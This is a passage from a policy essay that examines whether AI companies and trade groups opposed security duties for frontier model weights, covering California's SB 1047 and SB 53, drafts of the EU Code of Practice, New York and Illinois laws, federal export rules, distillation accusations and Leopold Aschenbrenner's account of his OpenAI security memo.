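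The firm also called the bill unnecessary because existing law already makes it a crime to build weapons of mass destruction or launch large cyberattacks. But an intelligence officer working from abroad has little reason to fear an American court, so the main way to stop one is to keep the model weights out of reach.

The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* quotes several other opponents. The startup accelerator Y Combinator and more than 130 startup founders warned that "vague language" in the bill could "kill California tech". They also claimed that developers could go to jail for failing to anticipate misuse of their software, a claim Wiener disputed. Meta predicted that the bill would deter innovation and discourage the release of open models such as Llama. Google said it would make California one of the world's "least favorable jurisdictions" for AI.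 Microsoft also sent lawmakers a long letter. The article's quotations are too short to show whether any of these letters discussed theft or foreign spies, so the count below excludes all four.

The AI Alliance, which IBM and Meta launched with more than 50 founding members, called for a veto in a short public statement. The group argued that "undue burdens" on open-source development would limit startups' access to advanced models and make them depend more on proprietary systems. The statement did not mention security. An open-weight developer could have faced lawsuits for years over what strangers did with a model it published, so liability was probably a much bigger concern than espionage.

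Some startups supported the bill. The Assembly committee's record includes a letter of support from a coalition of "labs, startups, and other entities", which argued that the bill set clear standards for the largest developers. A startup that expected to stay below the threshold could support rules that only its larger competitors would have to pay for.

### OpenAI and Anthropic

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic criticised the clause, though both had more to lose from it, since they were likely to train covered models and owned weights that a state might want.

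In a letter to Wiener on 21 August, OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill because it believed the federal government should regulate frontier models. It argued that federal agencies had the expertise to handle chemical, biological and nuclear risks, and that states would compete with them for scarce specialists. It also wanted national rules to help the United States keep its advantage over China. Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024) reported Wiener's reply that the company "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill".

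OpenAI's objection resembles the argument that defence against spies is the government's job. But OpenAI wanted federal agencies to write the rules and manage dangers such as AI-assisted weapons, not to guard its weights or pay for their security. A federal law with the same security clause would have met the objection and cost OpenAI as much as SB 1047.

Supporters of California's bill included some people with national security experience. Longterm Wiki's *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047* lists Jack Shanahan, a retired general who had run the Pentagon's joint AI centre, and Andrew Weber, a former assistant secretary of defence.

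In the first of its two letters, dated 23 July, Anthropic (2024) told the Assembly Appropriations Committee that it would support the bill only with major changes. It agreed that developers should publish a safety and security protocol but thought that "the state should not prescribe or enforce what is in it". Under its proposal, the state could act before a catastrophe only if a company failed to publish or follow its protocol, lied about it or created an imminent catastrophic risk. After a catastrophe, the company would share liability if its protocol had fallen short of best practice in a way that contributed to the disaster.

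Anthropic did not mention the security clause, but its proposal would have changed the clause's effect by letting each company choose which attackers its protocol covered. Anthropic could have kept its existing ASL-3 standard without fear of a fine. It thought this approach should appeal to "honest skeptics" of catastrophic risk, who could decline, at their own peril, to guard against dangers they did not believe in. A lab that dismissed the threat from foreign spies could likewise have chosen not to guard against them.

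The proposal would still have put some pressure on such a lab, which might have had to pay after a disaster. But a disaster that follows a state theft is hard to trace to the lab, because the state would hide both the theft and its use of the model. Liability after the fact therefore gives labs less reason to guard against spies than against most of the dangers the bill covered.

Other parts of the July letter suggest that Anthropic was not trying to avoid security spending altogether. It wrote that the private sector lacked adequate incentives to manage catastrophic risks and that companies needed regulatory incentives to invest in "safety and security". It called its own policy a reasonable burden for any company able to train a covered model. It also suggested having a company destroy all but a few copies of a dangerous model's weights and store the rest "to a high security standard",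 as a substitute for the power to make the company delete the model. This would have saved a valuable asset, but it assumed that companies could guard weights well.

The legislature adopted many of Anthropic's suggestions. It dropped a proposed new state regulator, called the Frontier Model Division, and narrowed enforcement before harm occurs. On 21 August, Anthropic (2024) told Newsom that the bill's benefits now likely outweighed its costs, though Anthropic was not certain of this. It considered the result a "feasible compliance burden for companies like ours". It still had concerns about audits, court orders before any harm, short deadlines for reporting incidents, checks on cloud customers and broad protections for whistleblowers.

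Anthropic's letter on the amended bill is the most informative of the letters about cost. The bill still named advanced persistent threats, and Anthropic thought it could afford to comply, which counts against the idea that this clause alone frightened the labs. But after the amendments, a developer with weak security no longer risked a fine unless something went wrong. Anthropic may have found the clause affordable partly because its own amendments had helped make it cheap.

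### The trade coalitions

The SIIA (2024), a trade association for software and information companies, joined nine other groups in a letter dated 8 May. The California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber) led the coalition, which also included TechNet and the Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA). The groups called SB 1047's demands "vague and impractical, if not technically infeasible" and warned of high compliance costs. They applied this criticism to the safety tests, the shutdown duty and liability for other people's misuse of a model, but not to the security clause.

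The coalition also objected on security grounds to developers having to send sensitive documents to the new state regulator, and thought it "much more secure" for companies to keep them. That is a reasonable point, since a description of a lab's defences would help an attacker. In making it, the coalition also assumed that someone wants to steal such information.

Just before the final votes, the coalition urged legislators to vote no. CalChamber's *Floor Alert* compared developers to engine makers who would have to guarantee that nobody could build a dangerous vehicle around their engine. The comparison is about misuse by customers and does not fit theft very well, because a developer has much more control over who can enter its data centre than over what its customers do.

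The R Street Institute, a Washington think tank that favours limited government, brought together a group of organisations and individuals for its *Coalition Letter on California bill SB-1047*. They thought compliance would be "expensive and time consuming" for many companies, and gave as examples following guidance from several sources and paying fees to the regulator. Security was not among these examples. They also predicted that the bill would gradually end open-source AI near the frontier.

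Most members of these coalitions had no model weights to protect. The May letter's signatories included the California Land Title Association, and by June the registered opponents also included the Flasher Barricade Association. Such groups probably opposed the bill as a new burden on business in general, or to support their allies, since they could not have been worried about the cost of protecting a frontier lab from spies. A letter written to satisfy all of them would naturally focus on liability and penalties, which every business understands.

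### Counting the arguments

The table covers eight letters and public statements.

| Letter or statement | Mentions the security clause | Disputes the threat from states | Objects to the cost of security | Main targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIIA and nine other groups, May | No | No | Only to compliance costs in general | Liability, vague standards, shutdown, limits on open models |
| R Street Institute coalition | No | No | Only to compliance costs in general | Liability, the threshold, limits on open models |
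| Anthropic, July | No | No | No | Enforcement before harm, the new regulator |
| Andreessen Horowitz, August | Yes | No | Yes, in a list of burdens | Effects on startups, liability, shutdown, limits on open models |
| OpenAI, August | No | No | No | State regulation of a national matter |
| Anthropic, August | No | No | No | Audits and court orders, though it favours the bill on balance |
| CalChamber coalition, August | No | No | Only to compliance costs in general | Liability, shutdown, limits on open models |
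| AI Alliance | No | No | No | Burdens on open models |

Only one of the eight letters mentions the bill's security clause, and only that letter objects to the cost of security. None disputes that nation-states want the models or could steal them. All eight object to other parts of the bill. The letters represent fewer than eight independent views, because Anthropic wrote two of them and much the same coalition wrote two others.

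Some opponents of the bill questioned whether AI models could cause a catastrophe. CalChamber publicised a letter in which Representative Zoe Lofgren called the bill skewed towards "hypothetical existential risks", and a statement in which academic researchers called its public benefits "unscientific" and "hypothetical". A person could agree with these critics and still expect a foreign government to steal a model for its commercial value.

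### The objection that nobody can keep such attackers out

The most direct criticism of the clause came from outside these letters. As the bill was on its way to Newsom, one critic called the clause the bill's biggest flaw, arguing that no company can keep a patient, dedicated adversary out of its network because all software has weaknesses and people make mistakes that a good attacker will exploit. The critic cited the war between Russia and Ukraine, in which hackers repeatedly broke into heavily protected networks. On this view, the bill would have punished developers for failing to stop intrusions that even defence ministries cannot stop.

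The reply is that the bill required only protections appropriate to the risks, so a developer could comply and still lose its weights to a spy. The critic had quoted an older draft that lacked the word "reasonable" and started annual audits in 2028 instead of 2026. *California's Legislature Passes Major AI Regulation to Implement Safety, Security Measures*, from the security professionals' association ASIS International, also gave the outdated 2028 date and described a regulator that the legislature had already dropped. The older draft also required only "appropriate" protections, so if the objection means that developers had to guarantee security, it fails against both versions.

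A narrower form of the objection still holds, which is that a developer might expect to be blamed for a serious theft however careful it had been. Investigators would know which weakness the thief had used, and almost any defence looks inadequate in hindsight. The bill offered some protection by making the quality of a developer's protocol, and how faithfully the developer had followed it, relevant to whether it had taken reasonable care. Whether that would have been enough depends on how California's courts would have treated a lab whose dangerous model had been stolen.

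The critic also complained that developers alone would bear the blame when security products failed, because standard software licences exclude most claims against the firms that make them. A large lab can negotiate better terms or buy insurance, but its security supplier is unlikely to insure it. One flaw in a widely used product could expose all the supplier's customers at once and bankrupt the supplier before it had paid them. The critic wanted the federal government to regulate software makers first.

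The annual audit was meant to improve security, but it could also have given attackers another way into a lab, regardless of who paid for it. An outside firm would have had access to the developer's unredacted documents, and a spy could have broken into that firm's systems and then sent the lab an infected file that its staff would trust. The legislature could have reduced this risk by setting security standards for auditors, but it could not have eliminated it.

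None of the eight letters contained these arguments, although a company looking for a reason to remove the clause could easily have used them. The coalition's remark about "technically infeasible" requirements came closest, but it was not about security.

### The argument that the bill would help foreign rivals

Several opponents used foreign governments as a reason to reject the bill. They argued that it would make AI development in California slower and more expensive, and that companies in other countries, which would not have to follow it, would catch up with American developers or overtake them. This, they said, would leave the United States less safe than if the bill had never passed.

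Andreessen Horowitz wrote that Chinese companies were "rapidly catching up" and cited the US government's view that China might exploit AI to undermine national security. CalChamber claimed that the bill would make California "more vulnerable to global threats" by weakening companies whose technology could protect people from dangerous models built elsewhere. Ion Stoica, a co-founder of the AI company Databricks, told The Markup that foreign open models, probably Chinese ones, would overtake American ones within a year if the bill passed.

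These arguments treat a hostile state with powerful AI as a real danger. A company that believes this could hardly deny that such a state would want American model weights. If the American lead matters, so does theft, because stolen weights could close much of the gap at once. The arguments therefore support a strong security clause as well as opposition to the rest of the bill.

Whether better security would help or hurt America's lead over China depends on how much it slows research and how many thefts it prevents. Suppose American labs are nine months ahead, a theft would erase the whole lead, and better security would cut the chance of a theft in a given year by 20 percentage points. The security would then save an average of 1.8 months of lead a year. If it slowed research by 10 per cent, the labs would lose 1.2 months a year, and the security would be worth having even for someone who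 cared only about staying ahead of China. If it slowed research by 20 per cent, they would lose 2.4 months a year, and the lead would shrink overall. These numbers are invented, and they overstate the benefit of security because a stolen model would become outdated as the labs trained better ones. None of the eight letters includes such a comparison.

Open-weight developers face a further difficulty with the argument because a foreign government gets their published models for free, so they can't claim to be keeping American technology out of its hands. They can argue that it is better for the world to build on American models than on Chinese ones, as Stoica's prediction implies. This is a serious argument for openness, but it implies that the spread of the weights is a benefit and that their theft is unimportant.

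### Why the letters said so little about security

The companies may have accepted the clause. Anthropic's willingness to tolerate the amended bill supports this explanation, and so does OpenAI's decision to oppose the bill without criticising any of its provisions. Both companies had their own reasons to prevent theft, so a duty to take "reasonable" precautions might have added little to their plans.

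They may also have cared more about the liability rules, which could have ended open-model developers' way of doing business and cut startups off from those models. Compared with that, a security duty with small fines and an unclear standard was minor. Trade coalition members with no weights to guard had even less reason to mention the security duty.

Companies may also have kept silent about security costs for tactical reasons. A company that complained about having to stop foreign spies would have looked careless, especially if the same letter warned about China. Objections about liability and innovation were safer and might have defeated the bill just as well. This explanation is hard to test because the other two predict the same silence.

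The letters do not account for all the changes to the clause. None of the eight asked the legislature to strike the words about theft or to add the word "reasonable". The Assembly committee said the June rewrite was meant to clarify the bill's language and scope, but did not say who wanted the words about theft removed. Committee staff may have cut them for brevity, or a lobbyist may have suggested the cut in a meeting. Drafts, emails and requests for amendments would be better evidence of motive than the finished letters, particularly if they showed a company trying to remove the reference to advanced persistent threats.

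## Industry responses to later rules in Europe, the US states and Washington

The European Union published successive drafts of its code for advanced AI models, and some of the companies' responses are public. Readers can therefore compare the changes companies wanted in a security provision with the changes later made, which the letters on SB 1047 did not allow. In Europe, companies complained that the provision was too detailed and burdensome. It later lost its fixed level of protection, but that was not quite what they had asked for. Most of the later American rules require less of developers, so companies have had less reason to argue about foreign spies.

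### Three versions of the European provision

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most advanced ones. It presumes a model is in this group if training it took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of SB 1047's threshold. Developers must give these models and their physical infrastructure an "adequate" level of cybersecurity, a word the Act does not define. The European Commission can fine a developer that breaks the rules up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover.

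Independent experts drafted the Code of Practice for the Commission as a voluntary guide to complying with these duties. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, those who led the safety and security work wrote that they had assumed only about 5 to 15 companies would be covered.

The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, 2024) set a fixed level of security in December 2024. It asked companies to protect unreleased weights in line with RAND's SL3, against insiders and "highly motivated and well-resourced non-state actors". It "encouraged" companies that expected states to try to steal their weights to aim for SL4 or higher. The drafters explained that respondents to the first draft had wanted more concrete measures, and said they expected feedback on the level they had picked.

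The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, 2025) kept SL3, made it a minimum and counted AI systems as possible insiders. The final text of July 2025, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), dropped the fixed level. Each company now sets its own "Security Goal", a list of the attackers its defences should stop.

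| | Second draft, December 2024 | Third draft, March 2025 | Final text, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level of protection | In line with SL3 | At least SL3 or equivalent | "Adequate", to meet a goal the company sets |
| Attackers every company must cover | Well-resourced non-state actors and insiders | The same, with AI systems among the insiders | Non-state outsiders and insiders |
| State attackers | SL4 or higher encouraged if the company expects them | Higher goals such as SL4 or SL5, with the conditions left to detailed measures | Covered if they are among "other expected threat actors" |
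| What the company protects | Unreleased weights and related assets such as algorithmic insights | The same, including training data and code | Models and their physical infrastructure |

The final text cites RAND's report only as an example of guidance. A company has to tell the AI Office, the EU body that oversees these rules, how far its defences align with standards or such guidance. The main commitment also no longer mentions algorithmic insights, although Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think a state with a strong AI industry might value them more than the model weights.

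The phrase "other expected threat actors" matters most for the cost motive. A company must include foreign intelligence services in its goal, and put in place defences that meet the goal, only if it expects them to attack. The final text is looser on criminals than the drafts were, because it sets no minimum level, but it could be stricter on states than the second draft, which only encouraged companies to prepare for them. Because the expense depends on the company's own opinion of the threat, a company that wants to save money has a reason to judge the threat to be low.

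A frontier lab would find it awkward to claim that it expects no state attackers. Anthropic, for example, has warned investors that state-backed actors could put pressure on its staff. But a lab could name states in its security goal and still do fairly little to stop them, because the Code does not say how often the defences should succeed. RAND's SL4, by comparison, should stop most standard state operations.

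The Code also exempts from its security commitment any model less capable than one whose weights are already public. The exemption would cover the leading labs' models if open models caught up with them, which had not happened by July 2026. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes a British and American government test of Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot. The test used 41 recent flaws in the software that runs code inside web browsers. The most capable closed models managed the most serious kind of attack on about 20 of them, and Kimi K3 managed it on none.

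METR, the evaluator that reviewed Anthropic's risk report, wrote sample policies that show how the versions of the Code differ in practice. Its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)*, based on the third draft of the Code, commits an imaginary company to at least SL3 for all its models, and to SL4 or above before it develops a model that can substantially automate AI research. METR adds that measures for SL4 and above "have not yet been developed". After the final text came out, METR still gave SL3 as an example for models that are dangerous in cyberattacks in its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), but noted that the Code did not prescribe it.

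### What companies asked Europe to change

The most detailed criticism of the second draft is in *Position Paper on v2 of the draft GPAI Code*, a joint paper by developers of general-purpose models that appears in the German parliament's lobbying register. The developers called the draft's approach to cybersecurity "overly prescriptive" and warned that "untested controls" could disproportionately burden organisations. They wanted the drafters to delete the measures on storing model weights and controlling access to them.

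This is a more direct objection to the cost of security than almost anything in the SB 1047 letters, and it comes from companies that train models. But they were objecting to SL3, a level meant to stop criminals and insiders. The paper does not dispute that states want the weights or could steal them. The draft had only encouraged companies to defend against states, so they had little to gain by disputing the threat.

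The developers wrote in their paper that existing rules already protect weights as intellectual property and that lawmakers should update those rules if they fall short. Intellectual property law may be enough against a rival company, which a court can order to pay damages, but it would deter foreign spies no better than the criminal laws that Andreessen Horowitz cited against SB 1047. The developers also warned that disclosing where weights are stored would help attackers. But the draft asked each company to keep a register of those locations, not to publish it, and a separate measure limited what companies would reveal about their defences in public documents.

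The companies had a stronger case against giving outside evaluators deep access to models, which they called a "red line". The draft would have let some evaluators look inside a model instead of only sending it questions, and each additional person with that access increases the risk of a leak. RAND also wants labs to limit how many people have it. As in the letters on SB 1047, companies were more willing to mention attackers when a rule would have exposed them to outsiders than when it would have made them pay for defences.

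The developers added that the security commitment did not suit open-source models. Under the draft, though, the duty ended once a company published its weights, so an open-weight developer would have had to protect a model only during training and before release. The commitment therefore did not threaten its business model in the way some critics feared SB 1047 would.

A shorter industry paper, *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, asked for "risk-based and outcome-oriented" security measures that defer to technical standards where possible. The draft already cited several of the standards the paper listed, but under the paper's proposal those standards would have settled the details. They cover information security in general and do not set a level of protection against a state that wants to steal model weights.

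CCIA Europe (2024), the European arm of one of the trade groups that opposed SB 1047, claimed that the second draft would "directly threaten the safety and security of AI models" and put trade secrets at risk. Reflecting smaller developers' concerns, the appliedAI Institute argued that complying with the third draft's safety and security section would take "significant institutional and financial resources" and make things harder for European developers. Its complaint covered the whole section, including risk assessments and reports, so it does not show how much of the burden came from security.

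### Why the fixed level disappeared

The order of events does not fit well with the idea that the drafters removed SL3 because companies complained about the security provision. The developers' joint paper responded to the second draft, but the third draft kept SL3 and strengthened the wording to "at least". SL3 disappeared only in the last round. One industry response from that round, *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, recommends merging the security commitment with others that overlap with it. It does not object to SL3, although it objects at length to outside assessments, reports on near-misses and the qualifications the draft required of evaluation staff.

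The change also differs from what the critics had wanted, which was outcome-based goals in place of detailed controls. The final text dropped SL3, which is itself an outcome-based goal because RAND defines it by the attackers it should stop, but kept a list of controls in an appendix. Companies may, however, replace many of these controls with others that achieve the same objective, which gives them some of the flexibility they had requested.

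A legal explanation is also possible. The Act requires only "adequate" protection, and companies had repeatedly complained that the drafts went beyond the Act. In the statement reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, the drafters mention "challenging legal constraints" and "difficult trade-offs", but do not link either to SL3. They may also have been reluctant to tie a European code to a scale that an American research organisation could revise.

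None of this rules out lobbying. About 1,000 people and organisations took part in the process, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025). The second draft alone attracted 336 survey responses, and the drafters held separate workshops with developers. A company could have asked for SL3 in a survey response or a workshop without the request appearing in the lobbying register. Minutes of the workshops held between March and July 2025 would be the best evidence of who wanted the change and why.

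Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and the French developer Mistral committed to signing the finished Code, and Meta refused, according to *General-Purpose AI Code Of Practice (Working Groups 2, 3)*. Meta's head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, cited legal uncertainty and measures that went beyond the Act. Security costs are an unlikely reason for the refusal, since the duty to guard a model ends when the developer publishes it.

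CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, judged that the safety and security chapter as a whole goes "far beyond current industry practices". The companies that signed were therefore willing to accept some new burdens. Their signatures are weaker evidence of their position on state attackers, because each company decides for itself which attackers it expects.

### State laws that require a description

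A law can require a developer to reach a certain level of protection, or only to describe the protection it has chosen. If the law requires only a description, the developer can write that its defences are not meant to stop foreign intelligence services, so compliance costs give it no reason to deny that those services are a threat.

California's SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, a year after vetoing SB 1047, applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish a framework that, in the words METR quotes from the law, "describes how the large frontier developer approaches" a list of topics, including securing unreleased weights against modification or transfer by internal or external parties. SB 53 omits SB 1047's reference to advanced persistent threats.

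The developer must also follow its framework, and the state can seek up to $1 million for each violation. A company that delivered SL2 would therefore break the law only if it had promised more, such as SL4, which gives a cautious lawyer a reason to advise promising less. The published framework does at least let customers, journalists and legislators see which attackers a company has left out.

SB 53 also requires less reporting of thefts than SB 1047, which would have made developers report every theft of weights. Under SB 53, a theft counts as a critical safety incident if it results in death or injury. An intelligence service that quietly copied a model for its own research would probably cause neither, so the law might never expose the kind of theft that would settle whether states are stealing weights.

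New York's legislature passed a more demanding bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. The original text required developers to write and carry out a safety and security protocol describing reasonable protections against unauthorised access that could lead to serious harm, "including by sophisticated actors". A separate clause required appropriate safeguards against an unreasonable risk of such harm, so a court could have found a company's defences inadequate even if the company had described them honestly. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it along the lines of SB 53. The amendments also cut the maximum fines from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones.

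Illinois followed with the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, signed in July 2026 and effective from January 2027. According to Nee's *Addressing emerging AI security requirements in new laws through AI model weights*, it requires large developers to adopt safeguards against theft of their weights, tampering and unauthorised access. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report, counts Illinois and New York among the states that California's SB 53 inspired. If the Illinois law works like California's, however, a developer would mainly have to publish its own plan and keep to it.

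| Law | What a developer must do about weights | Attackers in the text | Must it reach a set level? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Put reasonable protections in place | Advanced persistent threats and other sophisticated actors | Yes, one appropriate to the risk |
| SB 53, California | Publish its security practices and follow them | Internal or external parties | No |
| RAISE Act, original text | Describe and carry out reasonable protections | Sophisticated actors | Partly, through a general duty to have appropriate safeguards |
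| RAISE Act, as amended | Follows SB 53 | Follows SB 53 | No |
| Illinois Act | Adopt safeguards against theft, tampering and unauthorised access | Not reported | Unclear, but SB 53 was a model for it |

The labs were friendlier to these laws than to SB 1047. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 three weeks before Newsom signed it, writing that the bill would formalise practices it and many other labs already followed. OpenAI did not endorse it, but had asked Newsom to let developers comply with California's rules by signing the EU Code or an agreement with a federal agency. Both companies expressed support for New York's law after Hochul signed it, but still called for a federal one. A lab that already publishes a safety policy has to change little to comply, so its support for these laws is weak evidence that it would accept the expense of defending against state-level attackers.

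SB 53 closely resembles what Anthropic proposed for SB 1047 in July 2024, when it argued that the state should not prescribe the contents of a company's protocol. Singer and colleagues trace the law's approach to the California Report on Frontier AI Policy, which experts wrote at Newsom's request after the veto, so the resemblance may not be due to lobbying. Under this approach, companies design their own practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and government bodies check their claims. This makes sense when officials know less about the risks than the companies do, but it works less well for espionage by foreign governments, because intelligence services know more about foreign attackers than the labs do and a US state government has no intelligence agency of its own to consult.

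### Security for weights in federal rules and drafts

The federal government briefly had a rule with security conditions written specifically for model weights. In January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration, the Commerce Department issued its AI diffusion rule, which restricted exports of advanced chips and of the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Open weights were exempt. Companies from the United States and its closest allies could keep controlled weights in some other countries without an individual licence if they met security conditions. The Commerce Department clearly had foreign governments in mind among the possible attackers, because the rule's purpose was to control which countries obtained powerful AI.

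Companies argued mostly about chips. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that train advanced models, said the rule would do nothing for American security. Microsoft objected to limits on sales to countries outside the group of closest allies. Anthropic wanted the government to keep the rule and tighten parts of it. Nvidia had billions of dollars in foreign sales at stake, and Anthropic does not sell chips, so each took the position that suited its business. Their disagreement is weak evidence of whether either company would pay for SL4.

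The Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025 that it was withdrawing the rule, two days before companies had to start complying with most of it. The Commerce Department said the rule would have stifled innovation, burdened companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries. In this case, the government itself objected to the cost of a security rule. The withdrawal covered both the limits on chips and the conditions for weights, although hardly anyone had targeted the latter.

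Congress took a narrower approach in the defence authorisation act for 2026, the annual law that sets military policy. The act directs the Pentagon to write a security framework for the AI it buys, including the models' weights. The framework must deal with insiders, tampering and theft, and the Pentagon is to apply it through its contracts. A lab can decline the contract or try to recover the cost of compliance in its price, and either option weakens its motive to dispute the threat.

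The federal drafts of 2026 are broader, but the reports on them do not describe a separate duty to guard weights. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft that would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. It would also bar states from regulating the development of AI models for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. The duty to address and disclose catastrophic risks would also cover security if a regulator decided that a stolen model is such a risk.

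In the Senate, John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a bill that would give developers a duty of care. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays a Reuters report that companies would have to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks, and that the government could block the release of models it judged unsafe. The senators had published no text by mid-September. Blocking a release would not prevent theft, because the model would still be on the developer's servers. It might even make theft more attractive, since a state could not buy access to the model.

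Anthropic circulated its own bill in Congress, which Politico published in October 2026. The Next Web reported that the bill would let the government block a model only if it proved an imminent catastrophic risk in court, and that safety advocates thought it weaker than the main bill before Congress. The reported terms also cover evaluators and state laws, but include no duty to protect model weights.

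| Federal text | Duty to secure weights | Who would have to comply |
|---|---|---|
| AI diffusion rule, January 2025 (withdrawn) | Yes, as a condition for keeping some weights abroad | Developers of the largest closed models |
| Defence authorisation act for 2026 | Yes, through a framework the Pentagon writes | Companies that sell AI to the Pentagon |
| Obernolte–Trahan draft | None reported, though its general duty might cover theft | Large developers |
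| Senate draft | None reported, though the duty of care might cover theft | Developers of the most capable models |
| Anthropic's bill | None reported | Frontier developers |

If the full drafts contain no such duty, companies have had no need to dispute the threat from states to defeat one. Their silence would then be uninformative, as it was in most of the letters on SB 1047.

### The export limits of June 2026

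The Commerce Department returned to export controls on models in June 2026. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the department ordered Anthropic to obtain licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person, including foreign nationals in the United States. The stated concern was that the models could help with cyberattacks. Anthropic could not quickly tell its foreign users from its American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone.

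The models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, stayed off for several weeks, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026). OpenAI also had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and divide it into restricted tiers after officials found that it had similar capabilities.

A suspension like this can easily cost more than a security team. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 averaged about $1.3 billion a week. If the two models would have brought in a quarter of that, and Anthropic lost all of it for three weeks, the loss would be about $970 million, enough to fund a $50-million-a-year security team for 19 years. The quarter and the three weeks are guesses, and the real loss was probably smaller because some customers would have switched to Anthropic's other models.

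The episode is only indirect evidence about restrictions on staff. The order's wording covered foreign nationals who worked at Anthropic as well as those who bought its services, but the shutdown reportedly happened because customers were difficult to sort. A lab already knows which of its employees are foreign nationals, so it could separate them in a day, but it could not easily replace them. If 30 per cent of a lab's researchers had to stop working on its best models and its progress slowed by 30 per cent, a rival three months behind would catch up in ten months.

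Labs therefore have good reason to fear an open-ended security rule even if they take foreign spies very seriously. A requirement to vet staff could become a ban on foreign nationals after a change of government or one embarrassing arrest. A company with this fear might resist a legal duty to reach SL4 while building much of SL4 voluntarily, and to an outsider it would look much like a company trying to save money.

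### Distillation and duties on others

Labs have been much more willing to publicise foreign distillation of their models than other foreign threats. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude so that they could train their own models on its answers. The same month, OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek was still distilling American models. US agencies made similar accusations in September.

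Much of the burden of the proposed remedy would fall on people outside the AI labs. Anthropic argued that large-scale distillation requires advanced chips, which strengthened the case for restricting chip exports to China. Nvidia would bear much of the cost of that policy. Officials would have to investigate the Chinese companies, and any sanctions would affect those companies and their customers. The labs also pay for some of the response, since they have to detect suspicious accounts, check customers' identities and sometimes turn away honest customers.

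A company driven by cost would probably emphasize threats that others must pay to stop and play down those it must pay to stop itself. The labs' record on binding duties partly fits this pattern. Anthropic supported SB 53, and its chief executive has called for rules that would block training past certain thresholds unless security improves. OpenAI signed the EU Code but opposed SB 1047. Anthropic recommends roughly SL4 for the industry's most dangerous models, but the reported terms of the bill it circulated in Congress do not require it.

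There is an innocent explanation for the contrast. A lab can see distillation in its own records, count the accounts involved and name the companies it thinks are responsible. It may never find out that a spy has copied its weights, and if it does, it may keep quiet to avoid revealing the weakness to other attackers. Distillation also produces competing models that take customers from the lab, and any business would complain about that, whatever it thought of security rules. A lab also cannot stop a foreign company from buying chips, so it has to ask the government for help.

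The complaints also make it harder for labs to deny that states are a threat. A lab that tells Congress that Chinese developers will open thousands of fake accounts to imitate its model can hardly claim that nobody in China wants the model itself. It could still argue that distillation is so cheap that a state has no need to steal the weights, but that argument is weaker for unreleased models, which outsiders cannot query.

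A better comparison would be a bill that both tightened chip controls and required labs to reach SL4. If a lab supported the chip controls but tried to remove the SL4 requirement, an offer to pay for the defences and the lost research time would help show whether it objected because of cost or for another reason, such as fear of a ban on foreign staff.

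## Testimony from insiders and public statements by founders and investors

Testimony from people who watched a lab decide what to spend on security should be better evidence of its motives than letters to legislators, which lobbyists word carefully. Several insiders have spoken, mostly after leaving their jobs and often anonymously. They describe managers who put speed ahead of security, but hardly any who argued that foreign spies were not a threat. Some of the best-known defenders of open models say that spies can get into the labs easily or already have.

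### Aschenbrenner's memo to OpenAI's board

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on an OpenAI team that studied how to control AI systems more capable than people. In June 2024 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he had written an internal memo the year before about the company's security, which he thought was "egregiously insufficient" to stop foreign actors from stealing model weights or key techniques. He showed the memo to a few colleagues and a couple of senior managers, who mostly called it helpful. A few weeks later, after a major security incident, he sent it to some board members.

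By his account, the board then pressed the company's leaders about security, and within days he learned that the leaders were very unhappy with him. Human resources gave him an official warning, and its representative told him that worrying about espionage by the Chinese Communist Party was racist and unconstructive.

OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner in spring 2024 and told employees that he had leaked information. He says the supposed leak was a document about safety and security that he had written and shared with three outside researchers for feedback, after removing a sensitive detail. When he asked what was confidential in it, the company pointed to a line about planning for human-level AI by 2027 or 2028. Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board* states the claim most broadly. When Patel pressed him, Aschenbrenner said OpenAI had told him that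 he was being fired rather than warned because he had already received a warning over the memo.

An OpenAI spokesperson said the company appreciated the concerns he had raised but that "this did not lead to his separation", according to a New York Times article reprinted in The Star as *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024). Outsiders can't tell who is right without the written warning or a record of the dismissal meeting.

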